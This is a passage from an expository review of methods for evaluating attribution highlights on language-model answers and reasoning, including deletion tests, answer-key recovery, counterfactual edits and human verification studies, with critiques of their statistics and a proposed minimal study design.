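| Total influence | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Same score for every sentence | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Necessary sentences only, unevenly | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Direct influence gets full coverage even though it ranks the shop's opening time first. The last highlight gives the opening time no credit, yet it loses a point because P1 has slightly too much credit. Coverage doesn't depend on the scores of irrelevant sentences, so the necessary sentences can all pass with half the credit between them, even if the other half goes to irrelevant ones.

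In the example Walker and Ewetz illustrate, necessary and unrelated sentences alternate. A highlight that gave every sentence the same score would therefore get a perfect 1, while the best average in their results is 0.635. Some of CAGE's gain in coverage may come simply from spreading credit more evenly. CAGE also scored best in the deletion tests on the same problems, which is better evidence that it ranks the sentences well.

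The answer key is also rather crude. It counts every original sentence as necessary, so if the pencil problem were in the set, a highlight would have to include P3 to match it. The words "Unrelated sentence." are probably easier for a model to ignore than a distractor with a number in it, like the opening time.

### When the answer key is incomplete

For more natural questions, researchers rely on evidence marked by annotators, such as the supporting facts in HotpotQA. On 66 HotpotQA questions that the model answered correctly, FlashTrace had a recovery rate of 0.384, compared with 0.335 for context length probing, the next best method, and 0.268 for information flow routes.

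These scores may look low partly because the maximum possible score is low. The key counts every token in the supporting paragraphs as necessary. If those paragraphs make up a quarter of the prompt, the top tenth of tokens can contain at most 40 percent of them, and 0.384 would be close to the maximum. Reporting the highest possible recovery alongside the actual figure would show how close each score is to that limit.

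A harder problem is that several different sets of facts can support the same answer. Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, measured how many valid facts a typical reference explanation leaves out. They used about 4,400 school science questions, each with one reference explanation averaging six facts. For each question, two language models selected the facts most likely to be relevant from a collection of about 9,000. Experienced science teachers then rated these facts from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (core), giving 126,000 ratings.

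The teachers agreed that nearly all the facts in the reference explanations were relevant, but they found about 80,600 relevant facts that the explanations had left out, roughly 18 per question. That total is somewhat generous because two teachers rated each fact and Jansen and colleagues rounded the average up, so a fact could count as relevant when only one teacher thought it was. Counting only facts rated important or core leaves about 43,600, or ten per question, which is still more than the reference explanations contain.

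They also had three systems build explanations for 50 questions, and compared ratings based on the key with human judgements. Under the key, an explanation was complete if it contained every important fact in the reference explanation. The human judges asked whether the facts led from the question to the answer without significant gaps.

| System | Complete according to the key | Complete according to people |
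|---|---|---|
| Generates facts as text | 10% | 44% |
| Ranks facts and takes the top eight | 36% | 72% |
| Fills in hand-written templates | 21% | 44% |

According to the key, the template system was twice as good as the text generator, but people judged them equally good. An incomplete key can therefore change which system appears better, as well as making all of them look worse. One of the paper's authors made the initial human judgements, though a teacher agreed with 89 percent of them.

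These systems selected facts to support an answer, not to show what a model had used, but the same problem affects attribution. If the pencil prompt also contained P5, "Each box has a dozen pencils", and the key listed only P1, a highlight on P5 would count as a miss even if the model had used P5. Researchers who plant the evidence can avoid this by including each necessary fact only once.

### One decisive example

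A model can infer a rule from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts in which a single example determines the answer. One task shows pairs such as "aa → aaaa", which could mean either adding two letters or doubling the number of letters. Only one example, "vvv → vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model has to turn "i" into "iii" instead of "ii".

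They built five tasks like this, plus a simple lookup task, and used them to fine-tune six models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. For each correct answer, they checked whether a highlight ranked the decisive example first among the ten in the prompt. A random guess would be right 10 percent of the time.

Removing one example at a time generally worked best. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours this method, because the remaining examples don't determine the rule. Among gradient methods, the best was usually the simplest, which adds up the absolute sizes of a token's gradients without multiplying them by the input. Integrated Gradients was consistently the weakest. Ye and colleagues suggest that the points between a blank and the real prompt no longer express the same task, so gradients at those points may provide little information about it.

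No method worked well on three of the tasks, which depended on features such as whether a sentence contained an adjective or began with "The".

Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model which example had helped it most worked better on larger models, especially on the lookup task. But when the researchers increased the number of examples from 10 to 100 for a small model, gradient methods did as well or better, while the model's own reports got worse. So a method that works on a small model with a short prompt may not work on a large model with a long one.

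In a further test, Ye and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT write out its reasoning on the adding task. They explained only the final answer and ranked the examples, ignoring any credit assigned to the reasoning.

| Method | Decisive example first | Decisive example in top two | Credit on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one example | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
| Size of gradient | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
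| Gradient × input | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |
| Random guess | 10% | 20% | – |

With written reasoning, every method found the decisive example less often than without it, and none ranked it first much more often than chance. Direct scores fail in the same way in the pencil problem. Ye and colleagues showed that direct scores fail here, but they did not trace the reasoning's share of the credit back to the examples. A method like CAGE might have done better.

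### When the model did not need the evidence

Even without written reasoning, removing examples did not always identify the decisive one, although the task seemed impossible without that example. To find out why, Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example from the prompt and had Gemma-2-2B answer the questions. Each task had two possible rules, A and B, and each rule was correct for half the questions.

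| Task | Correct without it, rule A | Correct without it, rule B | Removal ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: letter in a fixed position; B: odd letter out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| A: verb ends in "-ing"; B: starts with "The" | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| A: add letters; B: multiply letters | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| A: contains an adjective; B: in title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |

On the first two tasks, the model almost always assumed rule A. When rule A was correct, the model didn't need the decisive example, so removing it made little difference. That would happen for about half the questions, which matches how often removal failed. The adding task fits this explanation too, because the model had only a weak preference there and removal nearly always worked. The adjective task doesn't fit, because the model's preference was about as weak as on the adding task, yet removal found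 the decisive example only half the time.

The highlight doesn't seem to be at fault for the failures on the first two tasks. The task required the decisive example, but the model would have given the same answer without it. The main objection to all tests based on known evidence is that they compare a highlight with what a careful reader would need, while a model may have used a shortcut or its memory.

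Pan and colleagues try to deal with this by calculating recovery only for correct answers, reasoning that recovery makes sense only if the model used the evidence. But a correct answer doesn't prove that it did. If the pencil model had memorised its answer, a highlight on P1, P2 and P4 would still get full recovery.

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) provide a real example of a highlight that marks evidence the model did not use. They looked for the parts of a model that matter when it answers from a supplied text and those that matter when it answers from memory. To study answers from the text, they changed a fact in it, such as placing Seattle's Space Needle in New York, and examined how the model copied the changed answer. To study answers from memory, they replaced the answer in the text with something meaningless, such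 as a dash, so that the model had to answer from memory.

About ten attention heads accounted for most of the effect when the model answered from the text, compared with more than thirty when it answered from memory. The two groups had few heads in common. One of the heads used for reading the text focused sharply on the words containing the answer. Basu and colleagues used this head to build an attribution method, which cites the sentence the head attends to most. On HotpotQA questions that they describe as single-hop, the method's F1 score was about 20 percent better than the competing methods' scores. That result is little evidence of how well one head would find a whole chain of facts.

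The same head also attended strongly to the dash when the model answered from memory. A highlight based on this head's attention could mark the sentence about the Space Needle as the source of "Seattle", even though the sentence no longer contained that word. The researchers then increased several layers' attention to the altered words. The model switched to answering from the text in 92 percent of cases, so the original attention had evidently not been enough to determine the answer.

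### Changing the facts realistically

One way to answer the objection is to check that the model responds to the evidence before using that evidence to judge a highlight. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) did this in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* by changing the facts in a passage while keeping it readable. Unlike a deletion test, this gives the model ordinary text.

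In their main example, a model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in the description of each film, which is also what an annotator would probably mark. The researchers then replaced one or both of these words with "romance". The model still answered "yes" every time, so the highlights were wrong about what its answer depended on, even though they matched the evidence.

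Ye, Nair and Durrett turned this into a general test:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, such as that it compares the two films' genres.
2. Write realistic variants of the passage and record whether the model's answer ever changes.
3. Add up the original highlight's scores on the critical words.
4. Predict that the answer will change if this total is above a threshold.

A highlight scores well if these predictions are accurate. The table shows the results for 50 yes/no questions and for 50 questions whose variants added a distracting sentence. For the second group, step 3 instead measured the share of the question's total credit given to its main clause.

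| Method | Yes/no questions | Distracting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the more common outcome | 52% | 56% |
| Integrated Gradients | 72% | 72% |
| LIME | 72% | 74% |
| SHAP | 72% | 76% |
| Layer-by-layer attention attribution | 84% | 78% |

The last method, which the researchers developed themselves, applies Integrated Gradients to the attention weights of one layer at a time, so it scores pairs of words instead of single words. This suits yes/no questions, where the model should compare words in the passage with words in the question. The lead of 12 percentage points amounts to six questions. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's threshold to maximise its accuracy on the same questions. On a larger set of 276 questions with misleading sentences added, their method was right 70.0 percent of the time and LIME 67.7 percent.

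One of the distracting sentences exposed a shortcut. The question asked which government position a woman had held, and the model correctly answered "United States Ambassador". The highlight linked this answer mainly to the words "what government position" and hardly at all to the part that identified the woman. When the researchers added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, the model changed its answer to "United States secretary". An evaluator who only checked whether the highlight marked the ambassador sentence would have missed this shortcut.

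Evaluators could use the same idea to filter tests of known evidence. In the pencil problem, they could change the box size from 12 to 10 and, in a separate run, the opening time from nine to ten. A model that does the sum should answer 24 after the first change and still answer 30 after the second. If it does, evaluators have good reason to expect P1 in a highlight of total influence and to count P3 as a mistake. Because the model writes a new trace after each change, this check can't prove what happened in the original trace. But it would remove the clearest cases of memorised answers, and it takes only one run for each changed fact.

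The filter and the highlight would both still miss some influences. When Ye, Nair and Durrett reordered the paragraphs of a passage, the model often changed its answer. They suspect it had learned to favour certain positions, such as the first paragraph. A score for each word cannot show this kind of preference.

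## Testing whether highlights help people

A highlight can pass a deletion test and match the known evidence without helping the reader. Researchers test whether it helps by giving people a task and comparing those who see the highlight with those who don't. The table lists the usual tasks, ordered from those that provide the weakest evidence to those that provide the strongest.

| Task | What the person does | Fair comparison | How the result can mislead |
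|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Ranks or rates explanations | Different explanations of the same answer | People may like a false explanation |
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output | The same question with no explanation | The explanation may contain the answer |
| Verification | Judges whether an answer is correct | The same answer and steps without highlights | The score depends on how many answers are wrong |
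| Locating errors | Names the step that went wrong | The same steps without highlights | Planted errors may be unlike real ones |

### What people prefer

Ratings are quick to collect, but they mostly measure plausibility. For example, raters slightly preferred MExGen's mixture of sentences and phrases, but this shows only which version looked better to them, because they could not tell which was truer to the model.

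Nguyen and colleagues tested Plan-of-SQLs, their system for answering questions about tables, with rankings from language models instead of people. Three GPT models ranked its explanations against those of three other systems by clarity, coherence and usefulness, on 707 true-or-false statements from TabFact. The four systems had either all judged a given statement correctly or all judged it wrongly, so the GPT models could not favour an explanation just because its answer was right. Plan-of-SQLs had an average rank between 1.01 and 1.55, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

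These rankings correlated at 0.79 with how well the same models predicted each system's output, and at 0.70 with how well they spotted its mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such rankings could help select explanations before an expensive user study. But the correlations rest on only twelve points, and models did all the ranking. The correlations are also a poor guide when two methods perform similarly. GPT-4o ranked Chain-of-Table well ahead of DATER (2.04 against 3.35), yet verified more answers correctly with DATER's explanations (71 percent against 67).

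Studies have found mixed results on whether people's ratings of an explanation match how accurately they make decisions with it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used law-school admission questions, the explanations that people rated highest also led to the most accurate decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that people considered reasoning traces and their summaries the least helpful for understanding how a model reached its answer, yet people who saw the full traces tied for the highest accuracy. Researchers can't tell in advance whether ratings will match performance, so ratings can't replace measuring it.

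### Predicting the model's output

In the forward-simulation test of Plan-of-SQLs, people saw a table, a statement and an explanation, and predicted whether the system would answer TRUE or FALSE. The 32 volunteers were all computer science students, because one of the competing explanations was a raw SQL query. They gave 800 responses, about 200 for each system. Five language models did the same task. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

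| Who predicted | Text-to-SQL | DATER | Chain-of-Table | Plan-of-SQLs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.7 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4 | 75.2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 78.2 | 79.6 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.7 | 73.6 | 76.5 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.3 | 91.4 | 84.2 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79.1 | 86.6 | 79.1 | 90.6 |

The study had no comparison group that saw no explanation. With GPT-4o-mini, DATER answers 81 percent of TabFact statements correctly and Chain-of-Table answers 84 percent. Someone who ignored the explanations and worked out the right answers would therefore predict these methods' outputs about that often, nearly as well as people did with the explanations. Only the 93 percent prediction accuracy for Plan-of-SQLs is clearly higher.

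Even that figure is easy to explain. The last step for the Kentucky Wildcats statement is to return TRUE if there are four rows, and the reader sees it next to a table with four rows, so they can predict the output without understanding the earlier steps. Similarly, anyone who sees R2 in the pencil problem can "predict" 30 by copying it.

The lead over DATER is also only about 13 predictions in 200. Participants chose which system's explanations to see, so the groups may have differed in ability. Each participant gave at least ten responses.

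Asking about a changed input avoids the leak. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes simulatability as whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour on a different input. For example, a reader could study a highlight on the original pencil problem, then predict what the model would answer if Ana bought five boxes. The reader could not copy that answer from the explanation.

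### Whether model judges agree with people

Like people, four of the five model judges predicted best with Plan-of-SQLs. The fifth, Qwen, did slightly better with DATER. Nguyen and colleagues also compared three of the judges with people on individual statements. These judges made the same prediction as people 71 to 91 percent of the time, with the highest agreement on Plan-of-SQLs. The researchers suggest that language models could replace people in early tests.

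However, two judges who are both usually right will agree often even if they have nothing else in common. If a person predicts correctly with probability $p$ and a model with probability $q$, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

With Plan-of-SQLs explanations, people were right 93.0 percent of the time and Qwen 90.6 percent. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 85 percent of cases, but they agreed on 91 percent. For DATER, the expected and actual agreement between people and Llama were both 77 percent. These comparisons are rough because the samples differed slightly. They suggest that the judges shared some of people's difficulties with Plan-of-SQLs, but that Llama's answers gave almost no information about which DATER explanations would confuse a person.

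In the main experiments, only models took the verification test. GPT judges given Plan-of-SQLs explanations correctly judged 72 to 77 percent of TabFact answers, compared with 50 to 71 percent for the other systems' explanations. With GPT-4o-mini, however, Plan-of-SQLs answers about 83 percent of TabFact statements correctly. If the same proportion of answers in the test were correct, a judge that accepted every answer would have scored higher than all three GPT judges. On WikiTQ, where more of the answers were wrong, the GPT judges did better than they would have by accepting every answer.

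The design limits each step to one condition, partly to make steps easy to follow. In the same test, removing this limit unexpectedly made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini's verification accuracy on TabFact, which fell from 76.7 to 76.6 percent. Accuracy fell to 64.2 percent when a language model transformed the tables instead of a database doing so. The test is worth repeating with people, who may find long steps harder than a model does.

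### Judging whether an answer is correct

Verification is closer to what most readers want from an explanation. The most direct test of highlights is in the Highlighted Chain-of-Thought (HoT) paper, where Nguyen and colleagues had models tag the key facts.

In one study, researchers chose 120 tagged responses to maths and reading questions, half of them wrong, and made a copy of each without the tags. The copies are a good control because the words are identical. The researchers randomly assigned 63 students to see either highlighted or plain responses. Each student judged ten responses, with up to two minutes for each and no scratch paper.

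| Measure | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62.38 seconds | 47.26 seconds |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 78.82% | 84.48% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 72.21% | 54.83% |

Readers accepted 45 percent of the wrong answers in highlighted responses, compared with 28 percent in plain responses. With highlights, they were more willing to accept answers in general and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

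Whether this lowers overall accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. If $e$ is its error rate, the highlights change a reader's accuracy by

$$5.66(1-e) - 17.38\,e = 5.66 - 23.04\,e$$

percentage points. This is zero when $e$ is 24.6 percent. Below that error rate highlights help overall, and above it they hurt. Nguyen and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to estimate an average gain of 3.3 points over 17 datasets, on most of which their models were at least 80 percent accurate.

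That sounds reassuring until we include a reader who accepts everything.

| Model error rate | Plain | Highlighted | Accept every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| 23% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 77.0% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 50.0% |

Highlights give the best result only when the model is wrong between 22.1 and 24.6 percent of the time. If it were wrong less often, readers would do better not to check at all, and if it were wrong more often, they would do better with plain text.

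Overall accuracy counts every mistake equally, though mistakes are rarely equally serious. For every 1,000 answers from a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time, highlights would keep people from rejecting about 51 correct answers but lead them to accept 17 more wrong ones. Highlights are therefore worth having only if accepting a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, which may be true for homework but is unlikely to be true for a prescription.

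The break-even point is also uncertain because accuracy varied widely between students. If the two groups were about equal in size, the gain on correct answers is smaller than its standard error, while the loss on wrong answers is 2.6 times its standard error. The evidence that highlights mislead people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help.

The scoring may exaggerate both effects, though. Nguyen and colleagues recorded a verdict of "incorrect" whenever a student ran out of time. Readers of plain text were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Each time-out would lower their accuracy on correct answers and raise it on wrong ones, which is the pattern in the results. Reporting time-outs separately would show how much of the difference they explain.

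Some of the mistakes show how a highlight can mislead. One question was how many field goals a player kicked in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted two and answered 2, but didn't highlight a third later in the passage. For another question, the model highlighted the right numbers but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. A reader who checks only whether the colours match will miss both errors, because the highlights don't show what the model left out or whether its arithmetic is right.

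The tags did not affect model judges as they did people. Some judges recognised more of the wrong answers when the text was tagged (12 percentage points more for Llama 3.2 90B), and others recognised fewer. So even if a model judge agrees with people about what an explanation means, its results may not show whether the explanation's appearance will mislead people.

### When readers can check for themselves

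Whether an explanation helps readers may depend on whether they can compare it with anything. Palod and colleagues studied people who mostly couldn't. They showed high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each person saw one of five kinds of explanation and judged whether each of eight answers was correct. Four of the answers were wrong, and people earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are derived from the other published figures.

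| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.1% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept an answer whether or not it is right, and that only arguments on both sides improve people's judgement. Their figures support this less clearly than the paper suggests. Traces raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points compared with showing nothing, but raised acceptance of wrong answers by only two. Overall accuracy was the same with traces as with arguments on both sides.

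With 25 people per group, the gain of 6.6 points in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance in both cases. The two-sided explanation is still promising because people who saw it accepted wrong answers least often. Highlights could likewise mark evidence against an answer as well as for it, which requires a method that keeps negative scores.

In the study of law-school admission questions, readers could see the whole argument and check the model's reasoning against it. The comparison group saw only the model's prediction.

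| Support | Agreed when the model was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the model answered 60 percent of the questions correctly. People who saw only its predictions did worse than the model, while people who read its explanations did better. Explanations should help people outperform the model, but this result is absent from the HoT study at low error rates.

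Sun describes a 2026 fact-checking study that included highlights, written explanations and reasoning traces. None of them increased people's reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation. Participants often used the underlying evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. People who said they relied heavily on the AI used the explanations more, while those who relied on it less turned to the evidence.

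These studies suggest that it is safer to use highlights to find the evidence than to rely on them instead of reading it. The HoT study may have encouraged such reliance, because students had limited time and were told to judge each answer using only the reasoning provided.

### Finding the wrong step

A reader can reject a wrong answer by luck, but it is harder to name the step that went wrong by luck. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested both abilities with 125 university students. Each student saw ten solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats:

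- Plain text.
- Interactive text, which shows one step at a time.
- Interactive program, which presents the steps as lines of code.
- Interactive graph, which draws numbers as points and the operations between them as links.

All three interactive formats put the problem and a summary of its facts beside the solution, and gave each variable its own colour throughout.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step found | Average time |
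|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Participants were significantly more accurate with every interactive format than with plain text, on both measures of accuracy, but the interactive formats did not differ significantly from each other in verdict accuracy. No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper prints the same overall test statistic for verdicts, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake.

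The verdicts are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. Someone who called every solution incorrect would have scored 90 percent, higher than any group. An interface could raise students' scores just by making them suspicious, and because each student saw only one correct solution, this effect would probably have gone undetected. Zhou and colleagues chose the imbalance to cover nine types of error without tiring the students.

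The scores for finding the wrong step are more convincing because readers couldn't raise them just by being suspicious of a solution. They also had to find the mistake. Each solution had four to seven steps, so a random guess would be right 14 to 25 percent of the time.

It is less clear how much the colours contributed. They appeared only alongside the summary, the new layout and, in most cases, the controls for moving through the steps, so any of these could account for the improvement. Testing the plain text with only colours added would isolate their effect. Students' opinions only partly matched their performance. They were most satisfied with the graph and rated it best for finding errors, but found the program format most engaging and preferred interactive text for studying maths.

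These results conflict with the HoT study less than they seem to. Students had no time limit and had to point to an error, which probably made them read the steps instead of just checking the colours. The errors were also inserted deliberately, and a real model's mistakes may fit more smoothly into the surrounding text.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes a still more demanding measure, which is how often a model corrects a wrong answer on a new attempt after a person comments on it. This tests whether the person understood the mistake well enough to help fix it, although a model might also correct itself after a vague complaint.

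### Whether readers can see what influenced a step

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell by reading which earlier step led to a later one. If they could, their opinion of a highlight would be some evidence of its faithfulness.

Researchers took reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school maths problems. For a chosen target step, they removed each earlier step in turn and had the model write the target again. They always used the model's most probable token, so only the removal could change the result. A language model then rated how similar the new step was to the original. A rating of 2 or less out of 10 meant the removed step had influenced the target, and 8 or more meant it hadn't.

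Each question listed four earlier steps, only one of which was influential. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin without that step. All 80 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and answered the same 50 questions. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 percent. Neither a technical background nor more time on a question helped.

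The most popular choice for each question was right 40 percent of the time, so a group's judgement contains some information. But the figure was also 40 percent on the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same step, so agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. People scored 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9 percent on Qwen's, where the steps they thought were influential were right less often than random choices would be.

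One example helps explain why. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would probably choose the earlier step that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model began a different sentence about what to find first.

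Removing the restatement doesn't change the target because the 60 metres are still in the prompt. The test can therefore count a step as having no influence even if the model used it, which is the same weakness that leave-one-out has with duplicated facts. The remark about breaking the problem down affected which sentence came next but didn't supply the number, so a participant who looked for the source of the 60 gave a reasonable answer to a different question.

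Other features of the test also make it harder to conclude from people's low scores that they failed to follow the reasoning. Levy and colleagues excluded the step just before the target, where the dependence is often easiest to see, so in the pencil problem they could not have asked whether R2 depends on R1. Using only the most probable token can also produce a completely different sentence after a tiny shift in probability, and it hides large shifts that leave the same token most probable. The models may also have been able to solve such simple problems without most of the written steps.

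The study shows that people are bad at predicting what happens when one sentence is removed, which is narrower than Levy and colleagues' claim about how people understand reasoning text. But deletion tests measure faithfulness in much the same way, by removing text and checking what changes, so an evaluator who asks readers whether a highlighted step looks right will learn very little about how that highlight would do in a deletion test. Readers might even give the lowest rating to a correct highlight on "Hmm, let me break this down".

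Participants in this study saw no highlights, so the study doesn't show whether highlights would help. Highlights based on the same removals would reveal the answers. A fairer test would base the highlights on scores from another method, such as gradients, and measure whether people's predictions improved.

### When automatic scores pick the wrong system

Tests with people are slow, so developers often choose systems by how closely their highlights match annotated evidence. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) showed that this can favour a system whose answers people find harder to check.

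In one example, a system answers correctly but doesn't highlight the sentence that contains the answer. It still gets an explanation score of 0.5 for highlighting another relevant sentence. In the opposite case, a system answers wrongly and highlights the exact sentence that led to the error. This highlight would help a reader find the mistake, but it scores zero because the annotators marked only evidence for the correct answer.

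Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores that need no annotations. FARM removes up to $k$ highlighted facts and measures the share of answers that change, $c_{\text{rel}}$. It does the same for facts outside the highlight to get $c_{\text{irr}}$. LocA compares the number of answers found inside the highlighted facts, $I$, with the number found outside, $O$, out of $A$ answers in total:

$$\text{FARM}(k) = \frac{c_{\text{rel}}(k)}{1 + c_{\text{irr}}(k)}, \qquad \text{LocA} = \frac{I}{A + O}.$$

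One study compared an existing system with two new ones. The first new system, Select & Forget, chooses the relevant facts and discards the rest before answering, so its answer can depend only on the facts it highlights. The second is trained with a penalty for mismatches between its answer and the facts it chooses. Forty people judged answers to 25 HotpotQA questions. Each person saw either one system's output or the annotators' answers and evidence.

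| Measure | Existing system | Select & Forget | Added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined F1 for answers and evidence | 52.5 | 50.7 | 49.7 |
| FARM, up to four facts | 66.2 | 75.5 | 73.3 |
| LocA | 60.5 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| Correct verdicts, change from existing system | – | +9.2% | +10.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted, change from existing system | – | −9.3% | −6.4% |

The existing system ranked first on the usual F1 score, although people were least accurate at judging its answers. It ranked last on FARM and LocA, which also matched the systems' ranking by how many wrong answers people accepted. This is encouraging for deletion tests such as FARM, which has the useful control of removing unhighlighted facts too.

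The evidence that these scores predict human performance is still weak. Schuff and colleagues compared 19 automatic scores with ten measures of human judgement, but had only three systems to rank. Two unrelated measures have a one-in-three chance of ranking three systems in the same order or the exact reverse, so they would have found many such matches by luck. The systems also gave different answers, some of which may have been easier to judge regardless of the explanation. Their warning about F1 needs less evidence, because one clear counterexample can show that a higher score doesn't guarantee a more useful explanation.

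### A minimal study

A useful study can be small if it asks a narrow question, such as whether highlights of total influence help people decide when to accept a model's answer to a word problem. Four conditions would be enough, with random assignment and the same questions and answers in each:

- The answer alone.
- The answer and the written steps.
- The same steps with the computed highlight.
- The same steps with an equal amount of highlighting from a program that only matches numbers.

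Studies most often omit the last condition. If the simple program helps people as much as the computed highlight does, the benefit comes from the colour or the matching rather than from information about the model.

Half the answers should be wrong, so that the study can measure participants' performance on right and wrong answers equally well. The mistakes should be the model's own and include some that a highlight might hide, such as an omitted fact or an arithmetic slip. Participants shouldn't know the proportion. Because people may check less carefully when errors are rare, adding a second group who see only one wrong answer in ten would make the result more realistic.

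Participants would accept or reject each answer, name the first wrong step in any answer they reject, and predict what the model would do if one fact in the prompt changed. Researchers would record time and time-outs separately, and ask for ratings only at the end. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 40 percent in the acceptance of wrong answers, they would need about 350 judgements of wrong answers per condition. If each person judges six wrong answers, that is about 60 people per condition, or more if people differ widely in ability.

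A study should report two main results: how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Anyone considering the highlights can then combine these rates with their own model's error rate and how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and compare the result with accepting every answer unread.
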